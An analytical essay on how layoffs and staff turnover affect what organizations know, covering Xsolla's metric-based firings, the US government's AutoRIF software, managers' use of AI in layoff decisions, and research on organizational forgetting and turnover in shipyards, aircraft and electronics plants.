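In August 2021, Aleksandr Agapitov, the founder of Xsolla, a video game payments company, emailed about 150 employees to tell them they were losing their jobs. He wrote that his "big data team" had analysed their activity and tagged them as "unengaged and unproductive". The team had looked at Jira, where staff track tasks, and Confluence, where they share documents, as well as email, chats and dashboards. Game World Observer's *Xsolla fires 150 employees using big data and AI analysis* (2021) published a translation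 of the email.

Agapitov later said, in an interview summarized by Game World Observer, that Xsolla rated employees on a 100-point scale using 30 measures, including reading and writing articles in the internal wiki, opening and closing tickets, and taking part in meetings. He wanted to cut the payroll by 10% and was prepared to dismiss as many of the lowest-ranked employees as necessary. The Bell's *Top tech company uses AI to fire 30% of workforce* reports that Xsolla dismissed 147 of about 500 employees. If the cut came to exactly 10% of the payroll, the dismissed employees earned on average about a third of the company's average pay. Most of them worked in the Russian city of Perm, where salaries were much lower than in the American office.

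Agapitov said at a press conference covered by Game World Observer that the analysis left out time spent in code editors and in Git, which stores changes to code. A programmer who wrote code all day and rarely opened the wiki could therefore rank below one who did the opposite. According to the same outlet, a dismissed employee told an interviewer that staff did not know their ratings and that he had thought only completed tasks and his manager's assessments counted.

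Under such a system, the payments technician would earn nothing for answering colleagues' questions at her desk, but answering the same questions in a chat channel might put her near the top. A low score could mean that she gives little help or that she gives it in person, and the log alone doesn't distinguish the two.

Agapitov told Forbes Russia that 60 of the people on the list might stay after discussions with their managers. The managers may have known about work that the ratings missed, or they may have spoken up for people they liked. Xsolla survived, and three years later it was spending heavily on industry events to remain the top payments company in video games, according to Bloomberg Law's *Xsolla's CEO Spends Like a Billionaire on Back of Company Cash* (2024). But a company can grow after losing useful knowledge, so Xsolla's survival doesn't show whether the ranking put the right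 people on the list.

The role of AI is also uncertain. The Bell reports that Agapitov said an AI system had picked the 147, but in his email he credited a data team. Adding up 30 activity counts doesn't require AI, though a company could use a model to weight each one. Agapitov's descriptions don't show which Xsolla did.

### Management layers and length of service

A manager's *span of control* is the number of people who report to that manager. Companies that want fewer managers often set a minimum span. If 40 employees have one manager for every five people, there are eight managers. Raising the span to eight people leaves five managers, so the company has to cut three. It then needs another rule to choose which three.

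Circuit City was also reviewing its "spans of control and layers of management" in March 2007. In June it announced that it would cut about 600 store managers under a plan to assign managers to stores by sales volume, according to Chain Store Age's *Circuit City cuts deeper; 800 let go at HQ, stores* (2007). If the payments technician were formally the leader of her team, a rule requiring at least eight direct reports per leader would probably mean merging her team with another and removing one of the two leaders. Having only four direct reports would count against her, although she spends much of her time diagnosing problems rather than supervising.

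"Last in, first out" means dismissing the newest employees first. This would probably protect the technician, but it could remove someone hired last year from the company's bank who alone understands the bank's side of a failed transfer. It also removes the junior staff who might have learned the recovery from the technician, so the recovery depends on one person for longer.

The US government considers length of service in its layoffs, which it calls reductions in force. According to Reuters' *DOGE-led software revamp to speed US job cuts* (2025), personnel staff usually work through spreadsheets of employees' seniority, veteran status and performance. The Pentagon developed a program called AutoRIF more than 25 years ago to speed this up. It took data from the personnel system, applied the layoff rules and listed the employees an agency could dismiss.

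In 2025, developers at the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, built a web version of AutoRIF. They worked under the direction of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting team. The new version lets several people work on the same layoff and upload employee records instead of typing them in. Don Moynihan, a professor of public policy, told Reuters that automating bad assumptions leads to far larger errors than one person could make alone.

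None of the three kinds of data shows who depends on whom, unless a supervisor has considered it in a performance rating. Rewarding it there may become harder, because OPM has since limited high ratings to 40% of employees, according to Federal News Network's *OPM sets 40% cap on high performance ratings for federal employees* (2026). A supervisor with several strong employees will have to choose between them, and a high rating may be easier to defend with recorded output than with help given to others.

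Some accounts, including The New Republic's *What Essential Jobs Will DOGE's AI Mass-Firing Tool Accidentally Cut?*, describe AutoRIF as AI. The Reuters report describes only a program that applies rules to personnel records. In *Seems a bit DOGE-y*, Kunkler (2025) wrote in March that it was unclear how DOGE had modified the program or whether AI was involved. Kunkler also mentions reports of a separate plan to have a language model read employees' emailed accounts of their work and decide whether each person was necessary.

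The effect of the new version is also unclear. Reuters wrote its report just before OPM released the revamped software, so the report can't show whether agencies later used the software to choose anyone. Reuters notes that agencies had mistakenly fired some workers and had to rehire them, but that also happened before the release.

### Voluntary buyouts

In a voluntary buyout, employees decide for themselves whether to leave. Suppose the payments company offers six months' pay to anyone who resigns. Someone who planned to retire in six months can stop work now and receive the same money. Someone with a job offer elsewhere is paid to accept it. But an employee who expects to spend eight months looking for work would lose money by resigning. The offer therefore appeals most to people who are close to retirement or whom other employers want, regardless of how much the company needs them.

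Economists call this adverse selection. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, argues that nearly all of the US government's tools for shrinking its workforce, including buyouts, early retirement and layoffs, lead to it in some form, and that using them often weakens the government. Voluntary exits made up a large part of the 2025 reductions. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported that nearly 378,000 employees left 22 major agencies that year. In a separate report, GAO found that by the middle of the year agencies had approved about 144,000 people for a program that let them resign and leave later.

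Adverse selection affects tacit knowledge less directly than it affects general skill. Knowledge that is useful in only one company may even discourage people from leaving, because no other employer will pay for it. A buyout is more likely to remove such knowledge through retirement, since people near the end of their careers have often had many years to acquire it.

### AI tools and managers' own judgment

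According to HR Dive, 59% of the 1,000 US managers polled in a July 2026 survey used AI to help decide whom to lay off, and 43% at least occasionally let it make the decision unsupervised. However, 91% said they would override a recommendation they disagreed with. The survey was commissioned by ResumeTemplates.com, which offers templates for job applications.

These percentages come from a commercial, opt-in online poll limited to managers who already used AI to help make decisions about their staff, so they don't apply to managers in general. The managers described their own behaviour, and "using AI" could mean anything from ranking a department to checking a list someone else had written.

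The survey is more useful on what data managers have the tools consider. Among managers who used AI for layoffs, 80% had it consider performance and productivity scores, 57% attendance, 42% salary or cost, and 32% length of service. An AI model that receives only the payments team's closed tickets and salaries can't predict that the team would close 140 fewer tickets without the technician. A model that also received the team's messages might identify her role faster than a manager with a spreadsheet. But HR Dive mentions a report by PYX Labs, a research group, which found that AI had trouble interpreting employees' open-ended feedback, where colleagues might well mention her help.

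Researchers could test the tools' rankings against past records from teams that someone later left. They could give a tool only the data from before the departure, ask it to rank the members, and check whether those it ranked highest were the ones whose departures reduced output most. This would be a better test than a poll of users, which can't show how the tools rank people.

Managers do not necessarily choose better without software. They may favour friends, people who speak well in meetings or those who sit nearby, and they may not know who answers everyone else's questions. Agapitov defended Xsolla's ranking by arguing that an algorithm was less biased than a manager acting on personal views. Kunkler counters this kind of argument by saying that automated tools often repeat the bias in the data behind them.

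A written rule has the advantage that people can check how it was applied to them. A former government personnel official, quoted by Raw Story, said OPM's guidance on automated layoff systems required manual confirmation of all data and let employees examine the resulting lists. Xsolla's employees didn't know about their ratings, so they couldn't check them.

Seniority and high pay are weak evidence of rare knowledge too. Someone can spend 20 years doing work that several colleagues do equally well, or be the leading expert on a system that the company no longer uses. ABC News' *Circuit City Lays Off Employees for Earning Too Much Money* (2007) reports that Bobby Young earned $18 an hour after 20 years with the retailer. Neither number shows what his store lost when he left. The payments technician's long experience doesn't prove her value either. If her colleagues could close all 80 assisted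 tickets without her, her marginal contribution would be only 60 tickets, and judged by tickets alone, she would have been the right person to select.

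## What leaves with people and what stays in the organization

Suppose the payments company dismisses the senior technician. On the day she leaves, the company loses some of what she knew, and it loses more over the following years. It keeps what her colleagues have learned and what it has built into its systems.

### The order of the loss

When an experienced worker leaves, the organization first loses her own skill. From the next day, nobody can recover a half-finished batch, and the puzzling cases she used to diagnose take longer to solve or go unsolved.

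When the technician leaves, other people lose the connections they used to find help. Chiravuri and Ambrose (2002), in *A Theoretical Examination of Organizational Downsizing*, point out that a cut removes people who are direct sources of knowledge and also disrupts the networks that are indirect sources. The technician knew which colleague had dealt with which client, so questions often reached the right person through her. If all the advice in her team of five passed through her, the four who remain sit near each other but aren't used to asking each other anything. Chiravuri and Ambrose cite a study of General Motors in which restructuring destroyed informal networks that the formal ones depended on. Their own paper is theoretical, and they had not yet carried out the survey of IT departments they planned.

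The training of successors also stops, although the effect takes longer to appear. Employees absorb this kind of knowledge mainly by working with people who are applying it, according to MIT Sloan Management Review. The four remaining colleagues keep what they learned from her answers. Later hires learn it secondhand from them, and once all four have left, nobody on the team has watched her work.

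The last thing an organization loses tends to be the ability to notice that something is missing. *In Praise of Organizational Forgetting* (Easterby-Smith and Lyles, 2011) counts losing the original reason for a routine as a form of forgetting. The payments team runs its checks in a fixed order before each batch. If only the technician remembered which past failure each check guards against, then once the technician left, a manager could drop a check to save ten minutes and nobody would object. If a batch then failed, the team would probably blame the software rather than the missing check.

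These losses overlap in practice, and their order is based on reasoning rather than measurement. Researchers have measured how fast an organization's performance at a task declines when it does the task less, which is a cruder measure.

### How researchers estimate forgetting

*Organizational forgetting* is the decline over time of an organization's acquired skill at a task. Researchers estimate it from a learning curve, which relates the work needed for each unit to the organization's experience:

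y(t) = a × K(t)^(−b)

Here y is the labour needed per unit, K is the stock of experience, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from the data. If b is 0.3, doubling the stock of experience reduces the labour per unit by about 19%. In the simplest learning curve, K is everything the organization has produced so far. To allow for forgetting, researchers let the stock shrink:

K(t) = λK(t−1) + q(t−1)

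λ is the share of experience that survives from one period to the next. If λ is 1, the organization forgets nothing. If λ is less than 1, recent experience matters more than older experience. Lapré describes forgetting this way in *Inside the Learning Curve*.

In an invented example, a factory makes 100 units a month for a year and then nothing for a year. If b is 0.3, the monthly value of λ makes a large difference.

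| λ per month | Experience after the productive year | Experience after the idle year | Labour per unit on restarting, compared with just before the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 1,200 | The same |
| 0.96 | 968 | 593 | 16% higher |
| 0.75 | 387 | 12 | 2.8 times as high |

When output is steady, a factory that forgets is hard to tell from one that learns slowly, because performance levels off in both. Researchers therefore rely on periods when output changes a lot, but anything else that raises costs in those periods, such as a shortage of parts, can distort their estimates. Because λ covers every cause of decline, including departures, rusty skills and lost records, a low λ alone is not evidence that knowledge left with people.

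### Liberty ships and the L-1011

During the Second World War, American shipyards built more than 2,700 Liberty ships, cargo vessels of a standard design. In a 1990 study, Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple used monthly records from 16 of these yards to estimate how quickly the yards lost what they had learned. They estimated that a yard kept about 75% of its accumulated experience from one month to the next, so a yard that stopped building for a year would have kept only about 3%. Yards that opened later started out more productive than the early ones had been, so some knowledge must have passed between yards. But the researchers found no significant effect of hiring and departures on productivity, so their study is evidence that yards forgot quickly, but not that departing workers took the knowledge with them.

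In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, Thompson (2007) used richer data from the original records in the National Archives to control for changes in what the yards were building and to try other forms of the learning curve. He found much slower forgetting than earlier studies had reported, and possibly none. His earlier paper on the same yards, *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, found that the estimated rate of learning changed once he included investment in equipment, and that the yards had achieved part of their productivity gain by sacrificing quality. New equipment and poorer workmanship can both reduce the hours per ship, and a learning curve that omits them will count that reduction as learning.

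The Lockheed L-1011, a wide-body airliner, had seemed to provide separate evidence. When its output fell sharply in the mid-1970s, the labour needed for each aircraft rose. A learning curve without forgetting can't explain this rise, because its stock of experience never shrinks. In a 2000 study of Lockheed's production records, Lanier Benkard estimated λ, the share of experience retained from one month to the next, at about 0.96, which means a loss of nearly 40% a year. He also found that experience with one version of the aircraft carried over only partly to another.

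Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012) argue in *Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting* that simpler explanations account for such data at least as well. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had analysed the costs of another airliner, the MD-80, as economists at its manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas. According to *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011), the three first tested the idea by looking at costs before and after strikes, during which managers stayed and filled in for the production workers. Costs of both aircraft rose slightly around the strikes and soon returned to their usual level.

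They then built a model of production costs that included strikes, parts shortages and the number of aircraft grounded for maintenance. Grounded aircraft matter because airlines may demand parts from planes still on the assembly line. The model tracked the MD-80's costs closely, even when costs rose as the company increased output to meet new orders. They had no data on parts shortages for the L-1011, so they used a substitute measure, and the role of forgetting again shrank.

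The strikes are weak evidence about dismissals, since strikers come back. The L-1011 result depends on how well the substitute measure reflects real shortages. Even so, that result and Thompson's estimates together are a good reason not to apply the highest published rates of forgetting to a company planning to cut staff.

In *On The Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, Brachet and David (2011) used data on ambulance companies and their workers to separate two causes that λ combines, people leaving and skills fading. The decay of workers' skills accounted for a sizable part of the organizational forgetting they found. A company can therefore lose knowledge even when nobody leaves. If the payments technician stays but goes four years without a failed batch, her next recovery will probably be slower.

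### What stayed in a car plant

In *Organizational Learning Curves*, Epple, Argote and Devadas (1991) extended the learning curve to examine whether the knowledge a plant gains through production becomes part of the organization's technology. In *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, Levitt, List and Syverson (2012) studied a similar question with far more detailed data from a car assembly plant, covering one production year and about 190,000 cars. The manufacturer had just redesigned the model, rearranged the assembly line and introduced team working, so there was a lot to learn. The plant's computer system recorded defects at several hundred points on the line. The average fell from about 70 defects per car to about 20 in eight weeks, and was around 10 by the end of the year.

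Seven weeks after production began, the plant added a second shift of new workers, who had spent the previous week watching the first shift do their jobs. The new shift had slightly fewer defects than the first from the start, and averaged 5–10% fewer over the year. It should have started with many more if the first shift's workers had held most of what the plant had learned. The two shifts also had trouble at many of the same stations. Of the stations in the worst fifth on the first shift in a given week, nearly two-thirds were also in the worst fifth on the second shift, where chance would produce 20%.

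Absences had little effect on defects. Comparing departments and days, Levitt and colleagues found that twice as many absences went with about 11% more defects. They calculated that keeping absences across the plant at the level of a good week would have cut average defects by only about 1%.

They link this pattern to a simple system for reporting problems. Each team had a whiteboard where workers noted what was going wrong. About every two weeks, managers visited the team and fixed what they could at reasonable cost. Once they had changed a tool or procedure, the next worker benefited without needing to know why it had been changed.

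Levitt and colleagues also estimated that the plant lost 3–7% of its experience a week to forgetting, or roughly 14–28% a month, a range that includes the 25% estimated for the Liberty yards. But the weekly data are also consistent with no forgetting, and allowing for it hardly improved the fit of the learning curve. Defects were about 6% higher on Mondays than on the best day of the week, which could be because people forgot over the weekend, but could also have other causes.

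The study is strong evidence that a plant can store what it learns outside its line workers, but much weaker evidence that a company can safely dismiss people, because the first shift was still there when the second began, and workers who missed a day had teammates who rotated through the same tasks. Levitt and colleagues acknowledge that the first shift might have passed on everything it knew during the training week, although this wouldn't explain why the new shift did better.

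The researchers also did not measure what would have happened if the plant had lost the managers who acted on the whiteboards, but one result suggests that such support mattered. While the second shift was starting up, the first shift's defects were about 15% higher than its experience would predict, possibly because the plant had diverted resources from fixing the first shift's problems.

The plant's knowledge was also quite specific to each version of the car. When the plant introduced a second version, its defect rate started well above the first version's and took four weeks to fall to the same level. A third version still averaged about 16 defects per car in the last 12 weeks of the year, twice as many as the other two.

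### What decides where knowledge sits

The car plant got to practise far more often than the payments team does. At full capacity, one shift built 2,000 to 2,500 cars a week, so a faulty procedure caused the same defect again within hours, and managers could soon see whether a change had worked. The payments batch fails about once every two years, so the company gets few chances to improve the recovery, and the system may have changed by the next failure.

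What stays in the organization also depends on whether anyone has the job of turning a worker's observation into a change that remains after the worker leaves. At the plant, managers came round to read the whiteboards. The payments technician answers a colleague's question and goes back to her tickets, and nobody asks whether the same question came up last month. If someone did, the company could change the software so that the puzzling case no longer arose. It would then need less of her help, and that part of her knowledge would remain after she left.

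Some knowledge is easier to build into a tool. A program can check which payments in a batch have reached the bank and avoid sending them twice, but it can't easily predict how long a particular client will put up with a delay. For that, a company needs several people who have dealt with the client, much as the plant relied on teammates who knew each other's tasks.

All these arrangements work best while the task stays the same. After a redesign, a company needs people who can work out what has changed, but it may have dismissed them because the old process was running smoothly.

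### Fogbank

An organization can also depend on a feature of its process that nobody there knows is important. In the 2000s, a US nuclear weapons programme needed more of a material code-named Fogbank, which a government plant had last made in the 1980s. Few records remained, and nearly all the staff who knew how to make it had retired or left. The programme built a new facility and reconstructed the process, but at first the product was not good enough.

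In 2009, Los Alamos National Laboratory published an account of what had gone wrong. The original process had a feature essential to the final material, and the modernized process had removed it. The original makers had not known that the feature mattered, but they had produced good material for years because they kept working in the same way.

An exit interview could not have uncovered this, because the people leaving did not know it. A better manual would have helped only if it had recorded the production conditions in enough detail and its readers had followed it even where a modern method looked better. Experienced staff might have noticed sooner that the new material was different, but they would still have needed an investigation to find out why. The investigators came to understand the process better than its inventors had.

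Fogbank is well known because it is so unusual, and departing employees are aware of most of what they know. But a smaller version of the problem could easily occur in the payments team. The technician may always wait for a report to finish before restarting a batch, out of habit, without realizing that the delay gives the bank's system time to update. She would have no reason to mention the wait, and a successor who wanted to save time would skip it.

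### What a handover can transfer

Companies planning job cuts can try to keep some of the knowledge by arranging handovers. Schmitt, Borzillo and Probst (2012), in *Don't let Knowledge Walk Away*, note that many downsizing programmes fail to retain critical skills and experience. They suggest making specific levels of the organization responsible for retaining knowledge, and derive propositions about how this could work. The paper does not test them, but the basic idea is sensible, because if nobody else is responsible, the handover falls to the person leaving, who has little reason to check whether it worked.

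Documents are good for recording facts and fixed sequences, such as the number of the bank's night desk or the commands for a routine restart, but someone has to be able to find them. Easterby-Smith and Lyles describe a storage room at the glassmaker Pilkington, where each box of old records has a barcode identifying the person who deposited it, but no record of what is inside. To find anything, a searcher has to know what the depositor worked on, and that person may have left long ago. The archive is useful only while people at the company still remember who knew what. Technical records can also outlast the equipment for reading them. Aircraft designs from before 1990 are often on paper or microfiche, and few people still have access to the original filing systems.

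Conversation can transfer more than written documents can, particularly relational knowledge, but only if someone asks the right question. A successor who tries to handle an old case alone will get stuck somewhere and can then ask about that point. Asking the departing employee to write down everything important is less likely to bring out the same knowledge.

Shadowing, in which a successor watches the knowledge holder at work, can transfer things that neither would have thought to mention. How much it transfers depends on what happens during that time. The new workers at the car plant could watch the same operation hundreds of times in a week. With the figures used earlier, someone who shadowed the payments technician for a month would see her help with about 80 tickets, but would have about a 4% chance of seeing a failed batch if failures are equally likely every week. Six months of shadowing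 would raise that chance to 22%, so the successor would have to practise the recovery on a copy of the system.

The technician also needs to hand over her contacts. She can introduce her successor to the people at the bank and tell her colleagues whom to ask once she is gone. They may still hesitate to call someone they have never worked with, so it helps if the successor takes over some of the calls before she leaves.

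All of this takes time and the cooperation of someone who is about to lose a job. Circuit City's same-day dismissals ruled out any handover.

### When forgetting helps

Easterby-Smith and Lyles think that companies worry too much about losing knowledge. They distinguish unlearning, a deliberate attempt to get rid of unwanted knowledge, from forgetting, which may be unplanned. They argue that even forgetting can be useful, because it can weaken outdated practices and make room for new ideas. They also warn that a company that concentrates on preserving what its senior staff know may neglect what newcomers bring.

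The payments company might benefit in this way. Perhaps it sends payments in one large batch because the bank once required it, and the technician has become so good at recovering failed batches that nobody has questioned it. A newcomer without her skill might ask why the company doesn't send the payments one at a time, and so remove the need to recover batches.

Easterby-Smith and Lyles support their case with arguments and examples, not measurements, and they admit that forgetting can break up useful networks and help senior managers avoid blame for their mistakes. MIT Sloan's *Managing Organizational Forgetting* is more cautious about unplanned losses. It associates accidental forgetting mostly with the loss of valuable knowledge and attributes the benefits to intentional forgetting.

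Dismissing someone is a poor way for a company to forget selectively, because it loses that person's rare skills along with their outdated habits. Easterby-Smith and Lyles suggest methods such as regularly rotating staff between positions. If the company moved the technician to another team, her successor could question the old way of sending payments and still call her when a batch stopped halfway.

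## What studies of layoffs and departures have measured

After the payments company dismisses its senior technician, it cannot find out how the year would have gone if she had stayed. Researchers work around this problem by comparing many companies, or many teams within one company. Much of the research on layoffs compares whole companies and judges the result by profit or another financial measure.

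### Profits after a layoff

Guthrie and Datta found in *Dumb and Dumber* (2008) that US manufacturers that downsized were less profitable afterwards. They controlled for each firm's performance before the cut and for other differences between firms and industries. Their data covered 122 firms that had cut staff, according to Lab Manager's *The Tricky Truth About Downsizing*. The harm was greater in industries that were growing, spent heavily on research and development, or used relatively little machinery and other capital.

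Layoffs would produce part of this pattern if they destroyed knowledge. A firm that does a lot of research depends on what its staff know, and a firm with few machines can store less of its know-how in equipment. But the result for growing industries has a simpler explanation, which is that a firm that cuts staff while demand is rising will have trouble filling its orders, whatever the dismissed staff knew.

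In *Downsizing* (2004), Mitchell Williams tracked the "intellectual capital performance" of 56 listed US companies that had made large staff cuts in the mid-1990s. This is a measure of how well a company uses intangible resources such as its employees' skills. In most of the companies it fell every year for three years, then rose moderately in the fourth. The effect appeared to be larger in companies that relied on intellectual rather than physical capital. But all 56 companies had cut staff, so their scores alone don't show how similar companies fared without a cut.

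Muñoz-Bullon and Sánchez-Bueno studied layoffs in Spain that the press had reported between 1995 and 2001, and found no significant relationship between the size of the cut and later profitability. If lost knowledge were the main harm from a layoff, larger cuts should usually do more damage. The result doesn't rule out a loss of knowledge, because a company that dismisses ten people with interchangeable skills can lose less than the payments company would lose with its technician.

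The Spanish companies that offered employees incentives to leave did worse than the others. The adverse selection that buyouts tend to cause could explain this, but so could the cost of the incentives, or companies in deeper trouble having to offer more.

*Reducing slack*, a study of large industrial firms between 1977 and 1993, treats downsizing as an attempt to remove slack, or resources beyond what the work requires. It proposes that the result depends on how much slack a company has, whether it also redesigns its work, and whether it cuts before or after its performance declines. As in the payments example, cuts may help while they remove idle resources but hurt once they remove tacit capability. A sample with companies at both stages could show an average effect near zero even if the cuts badly hurt half of them.

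### Companies that were already in trouble

Suppose a company loses its largest client, so its profit margin is bound to fall from 5% this year to 2% next year, and it lays off staff in December. Anyone who compares the two years will see a drop of three percentage points after the layoff, although the layoff caused none of it. Conversely, a company may cut staff after an unusually bad year, recover as it would have done anyway, and wrongly credit the layoff.

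*Assessing longitudinal relationships between financial performance and downsizing* groups companies by their reasons for downsizing. In one group, performance declined before the cuts and showed no significant further decline afterwards. In the other, performance was volatile and falling before the cuts, then grew after them. Either pattern could mislead researchers about the effects of downsizing.

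Guthrie and Datta dealt with this problem by controlling for earlier performance, but a single year's results may not be enough. According to HR Magazine's *Downsizing in a downturn*, which reports research on companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange between 1980 and 2016, the trend over the previous two years also helps forecast a company's performance. Researchers also cannot control for what only the managers know. If managers cut staff because a client has privately told them it is leaving, the accounts will show the layoff before the lost income.

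### Layoffs, quits and dismissals

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies. In 2013, Tae-Youn Park and Jason Shaw published one on turnover and organizational performance that drew on 110 independent correlations. They separated three ways of leaving:

| How people left | Correlation with performance |
|---|---|
| Layoffs to reduce the workforce | −0.17 |
| Quits | −0.15 |
| Dismissals of individuals | −0.01 |

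Organizations with more layoffs or quits performed somewhat worse, while the rate of individual dismissals made almost no difference. Managers usually dismiss individuals for poor work or misconduct, so the company often gains about as much as it loses. Layoffs also remove people who do their jobs well.

These relationships are weak. A correlation of −0.17 means that layoff rates statistically account for about 3% of the variation in performance. Even that 3% could partly reflect the effect of performance on departures, since poor performance leads companies to lay people off and prompts other employees to look for new jobs.

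In *Meta-Analytic Review of Employee Turnover as a Predictor of Firm Performance*, Hancock, Allen and colleagues (2013) reported still smaller correlations, such as −0.07 in manufacturing and transportation and −0.08 for managers. The link was stronger when studies measured customer service (−0.10) or quality and safety (−0.12). They also found that turnover affects financial results through outcomes closer to the work. Profit figures are therefore a distant measure of the damage from lost know-how, which appears first in those outcomes.

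A later meta-analysis of 159 studies, *Collective turnover*, also found a negative relationship, and some evidence that it is curved. If it is, the harm from one more departure depends on how many people are already leaving.

### Lost knowledge, low morale and overwork

A study could prove that layoffs reduce performance without proving that lost knowledge was the reason. In the earlier example, the payments team closed 320 tickets in the month after the technician left, 80 fewer than the company had forecast, because her four colleagues no longer had her help. Suppose she had never helped anyone. The team would still have closed only 320 tickets if fear of being next had made each colleague work 20% more slowly, or if each had needed to spend a fifth of the week on paperwork that she used to do.

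The company could tell these explanations apart only by looking more closely. If the team had lost her help, it would do worse on puzzling cases but handle routine tickets as quickly as before. Fear would slow routine work too, and dismissing any other colleague might have caused as much of it. Overwork would ease once the company hired someone with ordinary skills to do the paperwork.

These distinctions are hard to make with employee surveys. *Impact of downsizing and restructuring decisions and processes on organisational knowledge* (Sitlington and Marshall, 2009) reports a survey of 646 employees at 81 Australian organizations that had downsized or restructured. The survey assessed tacit knowledge by asking about access to people with expertise, and organizational effectiveness through satisfaction, morale and attitudes. Among employees who thought their organization had become less effective,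 those who reported better access to knowledge also rated its effectiveness higher. The two ratings were not significantly related among employees who thought it was at least as effective as before.

Sitlington and Marshall infer that losing knowledge harms an organization, but that a downsizing can succeed without any gain in knowledge. The inference is plausible, but their survey supports it only weakly. Each employee supplied both ratings, so a demoralized employee might have marked everything down. They also split the sample by its effectiveness ratings and then tried to explain those same ratings within each half, which can distort the result.

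In an experiment published in 2020, Matthias Heinz, Sabrina Jeworrek and colleagues hired people to work two shifts in a call centre and laid some of them off before the second shift. The workers who stayed were 12% less productive than workers in comparison groups that had no layoffs. The people who left had worked only one shift, so they can hardly have taken much know-how with them. The researchers' evidence pointed to a reaction against unfair treatment. A company therefore can't conclude from a similar fall in output after a layoff that it has lost knowledge, because lower morale alone could explain the fall.

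To measure the effect of lost knowledge more directly, researchers have studied departures that the employer did not choose. These are less likely than layoffs to cause resentment, and they add less to the remaining employees' workload if the company replaces the person who left.

| Kind of departure | Anger or fear among those who stay | Extra work for those who stay |
|---|---|---|
| Layoff | Likely | Likely |
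| Quit, followed by a replacement | Less likely | Mainly training the newcomer |
| Unexpected death | Grief, but seldom anger at the employer | Likely until someone takes over |
| Early retirement, followed by a replacement | Less likely | Mainly training the newcomer |

### Phones built in the week after payday

In *The Hidden Cost of Worker Turnover*, Moon, Loyalka and colleagues (2022) studied how departures from a large electronics plant in China affected product reliability. They used the fact that workers often waited for their monthly pay before quitting. They traced nearly 50 million mobile devices to the line and week in which each was assembled, and counted how many needed repair or replacement during four years of use.

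Devices made in the high-turnover weeks just after payday failed 10.2% more often than devices made in the quiet weeks just before it. This difference is relative, so a failure rate of 5% before payday would rise to about 5.5% after it. Moon and colleagues estimated that the failures associated with turnover cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

According to the earlier working paper, Moon, Loyalka and colleagues (2020), the plant had 44 lines for this product, with about 300 workers on an average line. About 9% of workers quit in the week after the payday week, compared with 2.9% in the week before it. After each assembly task, a worker placed the device in a test fixture, which signalled a pass or a fail. No device could move on until it had passed, so every device that reached a customer had passed the plant's tests. Inexperienced inspectors can't have caused the problem either, because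 the tests did not rely on a worker's judgement.

Moon and colleagues think the tests missed flaws that matter only after long use. A battery that sits slightly out of place, for example, may supply power unevenly and gradually wear out the screen. The company watched quality closely, but its staff were surprised to learn that failures followed turnover. The company had the failure records, but the contract manufacturer that ran the plant had the records of who had quit.

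Other things besides turnover might change after payday, so Moon and colleagues adjusted for workload, backlogs and the plant's improvement over time. They then used the timing of payday to estimate the effect of turnover. Each extra percentage point of weekly turnover raised failures by 0.74–0.79%. At the turnover typical of the week after payday, this made failures 7.1–7.6% more common, less than the raw difference of 10.2%.

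This estimate assumes that payday affects the devices only by causing people to quit. It would be too high if the workers who stayed were also less careful in the week after payday. The researchers therefore analyzed the other weeks separately, comparing lines within the same week. Lines with more quits still produced more devices that later failed, but the effect was smaller, at 0.2–0.4% for each percentage point of turnover. A bad batch of components is unlikely to explain this, since all the lines drew on the same supply.

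These workers quit; the plant laid off almost nobody because Chinese law required large severance payments in most cases. The plant also replaced those who left, so the lines did not shrink. Fear of dismissal and overwork are therefore much less likely explanations than they would be after a layoff. A company also can't use the figures to estimate the losses from a layoff, because a layoff removes different people and leaves their jobs unfilled.

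It is also unclear how much of the harm came from lost tacit knowledge. Moon and colleagues suggest that the new workers had less practice, and that replacing people was itself disruptive because experienced workers had to change stations and help the newcomers settle in. A newcomer can become practiced fairly quickly at a task that takes less than a minute.

### Replacing experience with equal experience

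In an earlier paper, *Manufacturing Productivity with Worker Turnover*, Moon, Bergemann and colleagues (2019) used records from the same 44 lines to test for tacit knowledge more directly. They reasoned that if a line loses only individual practice, a manager can repair the damage by bringing in equally experienced workers from another line, but if workers also learn how to work with particular colleagues, some of the damage will remain.

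The researchers measured a line's experience as the total number of weeks its workers had spent in assembly. If a line has 1,000 weeks of experience and workers with a combined 100 weeks leave, it loses 10% of its experience. If workers with a combined 100 weeks then join from other lines, the net loss is zero.

Moon and colleagues measured yield, roughly the share of devices that pass every station's tests. They found that yield fell as lines lost experience, and that experienced replacements did not make up for the loss. A line that lost 9.5% of its experience in a week could expect its yield to drop from 93.7% to 92.6%. They estimate that such losses wasted at least $146–178 million of material over the product's life.

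Of the factory studies, this one comes closest to measuring tacit knowledge, but its result is fragile. In a simple comparison, lines that lost more experience did not have lower yields. Moon and colleagues argue that this comparison misses the effect because managers took people mainly from lines that were running well. To correct for this, they used events that changed how many people left a line but were unrelated to how well it was running, such as a wave of quits in the other buildings. To separate the loss of experience from the loss of familiar colleagues, they used cases where a line had two bad weeks in a row, because managers found it harder to supply experienced replacements the second time. If the second week differed from the first in some other way, the estimate could be wrong.

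Moon and colleagues also acknowledge that people may work better with coworkers they know. If so, breaking up a team would hurt performance even if no know-how were lost.

On a typical line, about 32% of devices passed every test at the first attempt. This fell to about 24% when new hires made up 9% of the line, largely because inexperienced workers mishandled the test fixtures and had to repeat the tests. Losing experienced workers had no detectable effect on this rate. A manager who tracked only first-attempt passes would have concluded that the plant had a training problem and missed the devices wasted when experienced workers left.

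### When a collaborator dies

An inventor may work with the same one or two people for years. In *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018) examined what happens to US inventors when a collaborator dies. They identified 4,714 inventors who had died at 60 or younger and matched each to a living inventor of the same age with the same number of patent applications. They then used tax and patent records to follow the co-inventors of both groups, about 27,500 people in all.

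Eight years after the death, the surviving co-inventors earned about 4% less than they otherwise would have, or roughly $7,000 a year. Their patent count, weighted by how often later patents cited each one, was 15% lower. Before the death, the two groups had followed similar trends.

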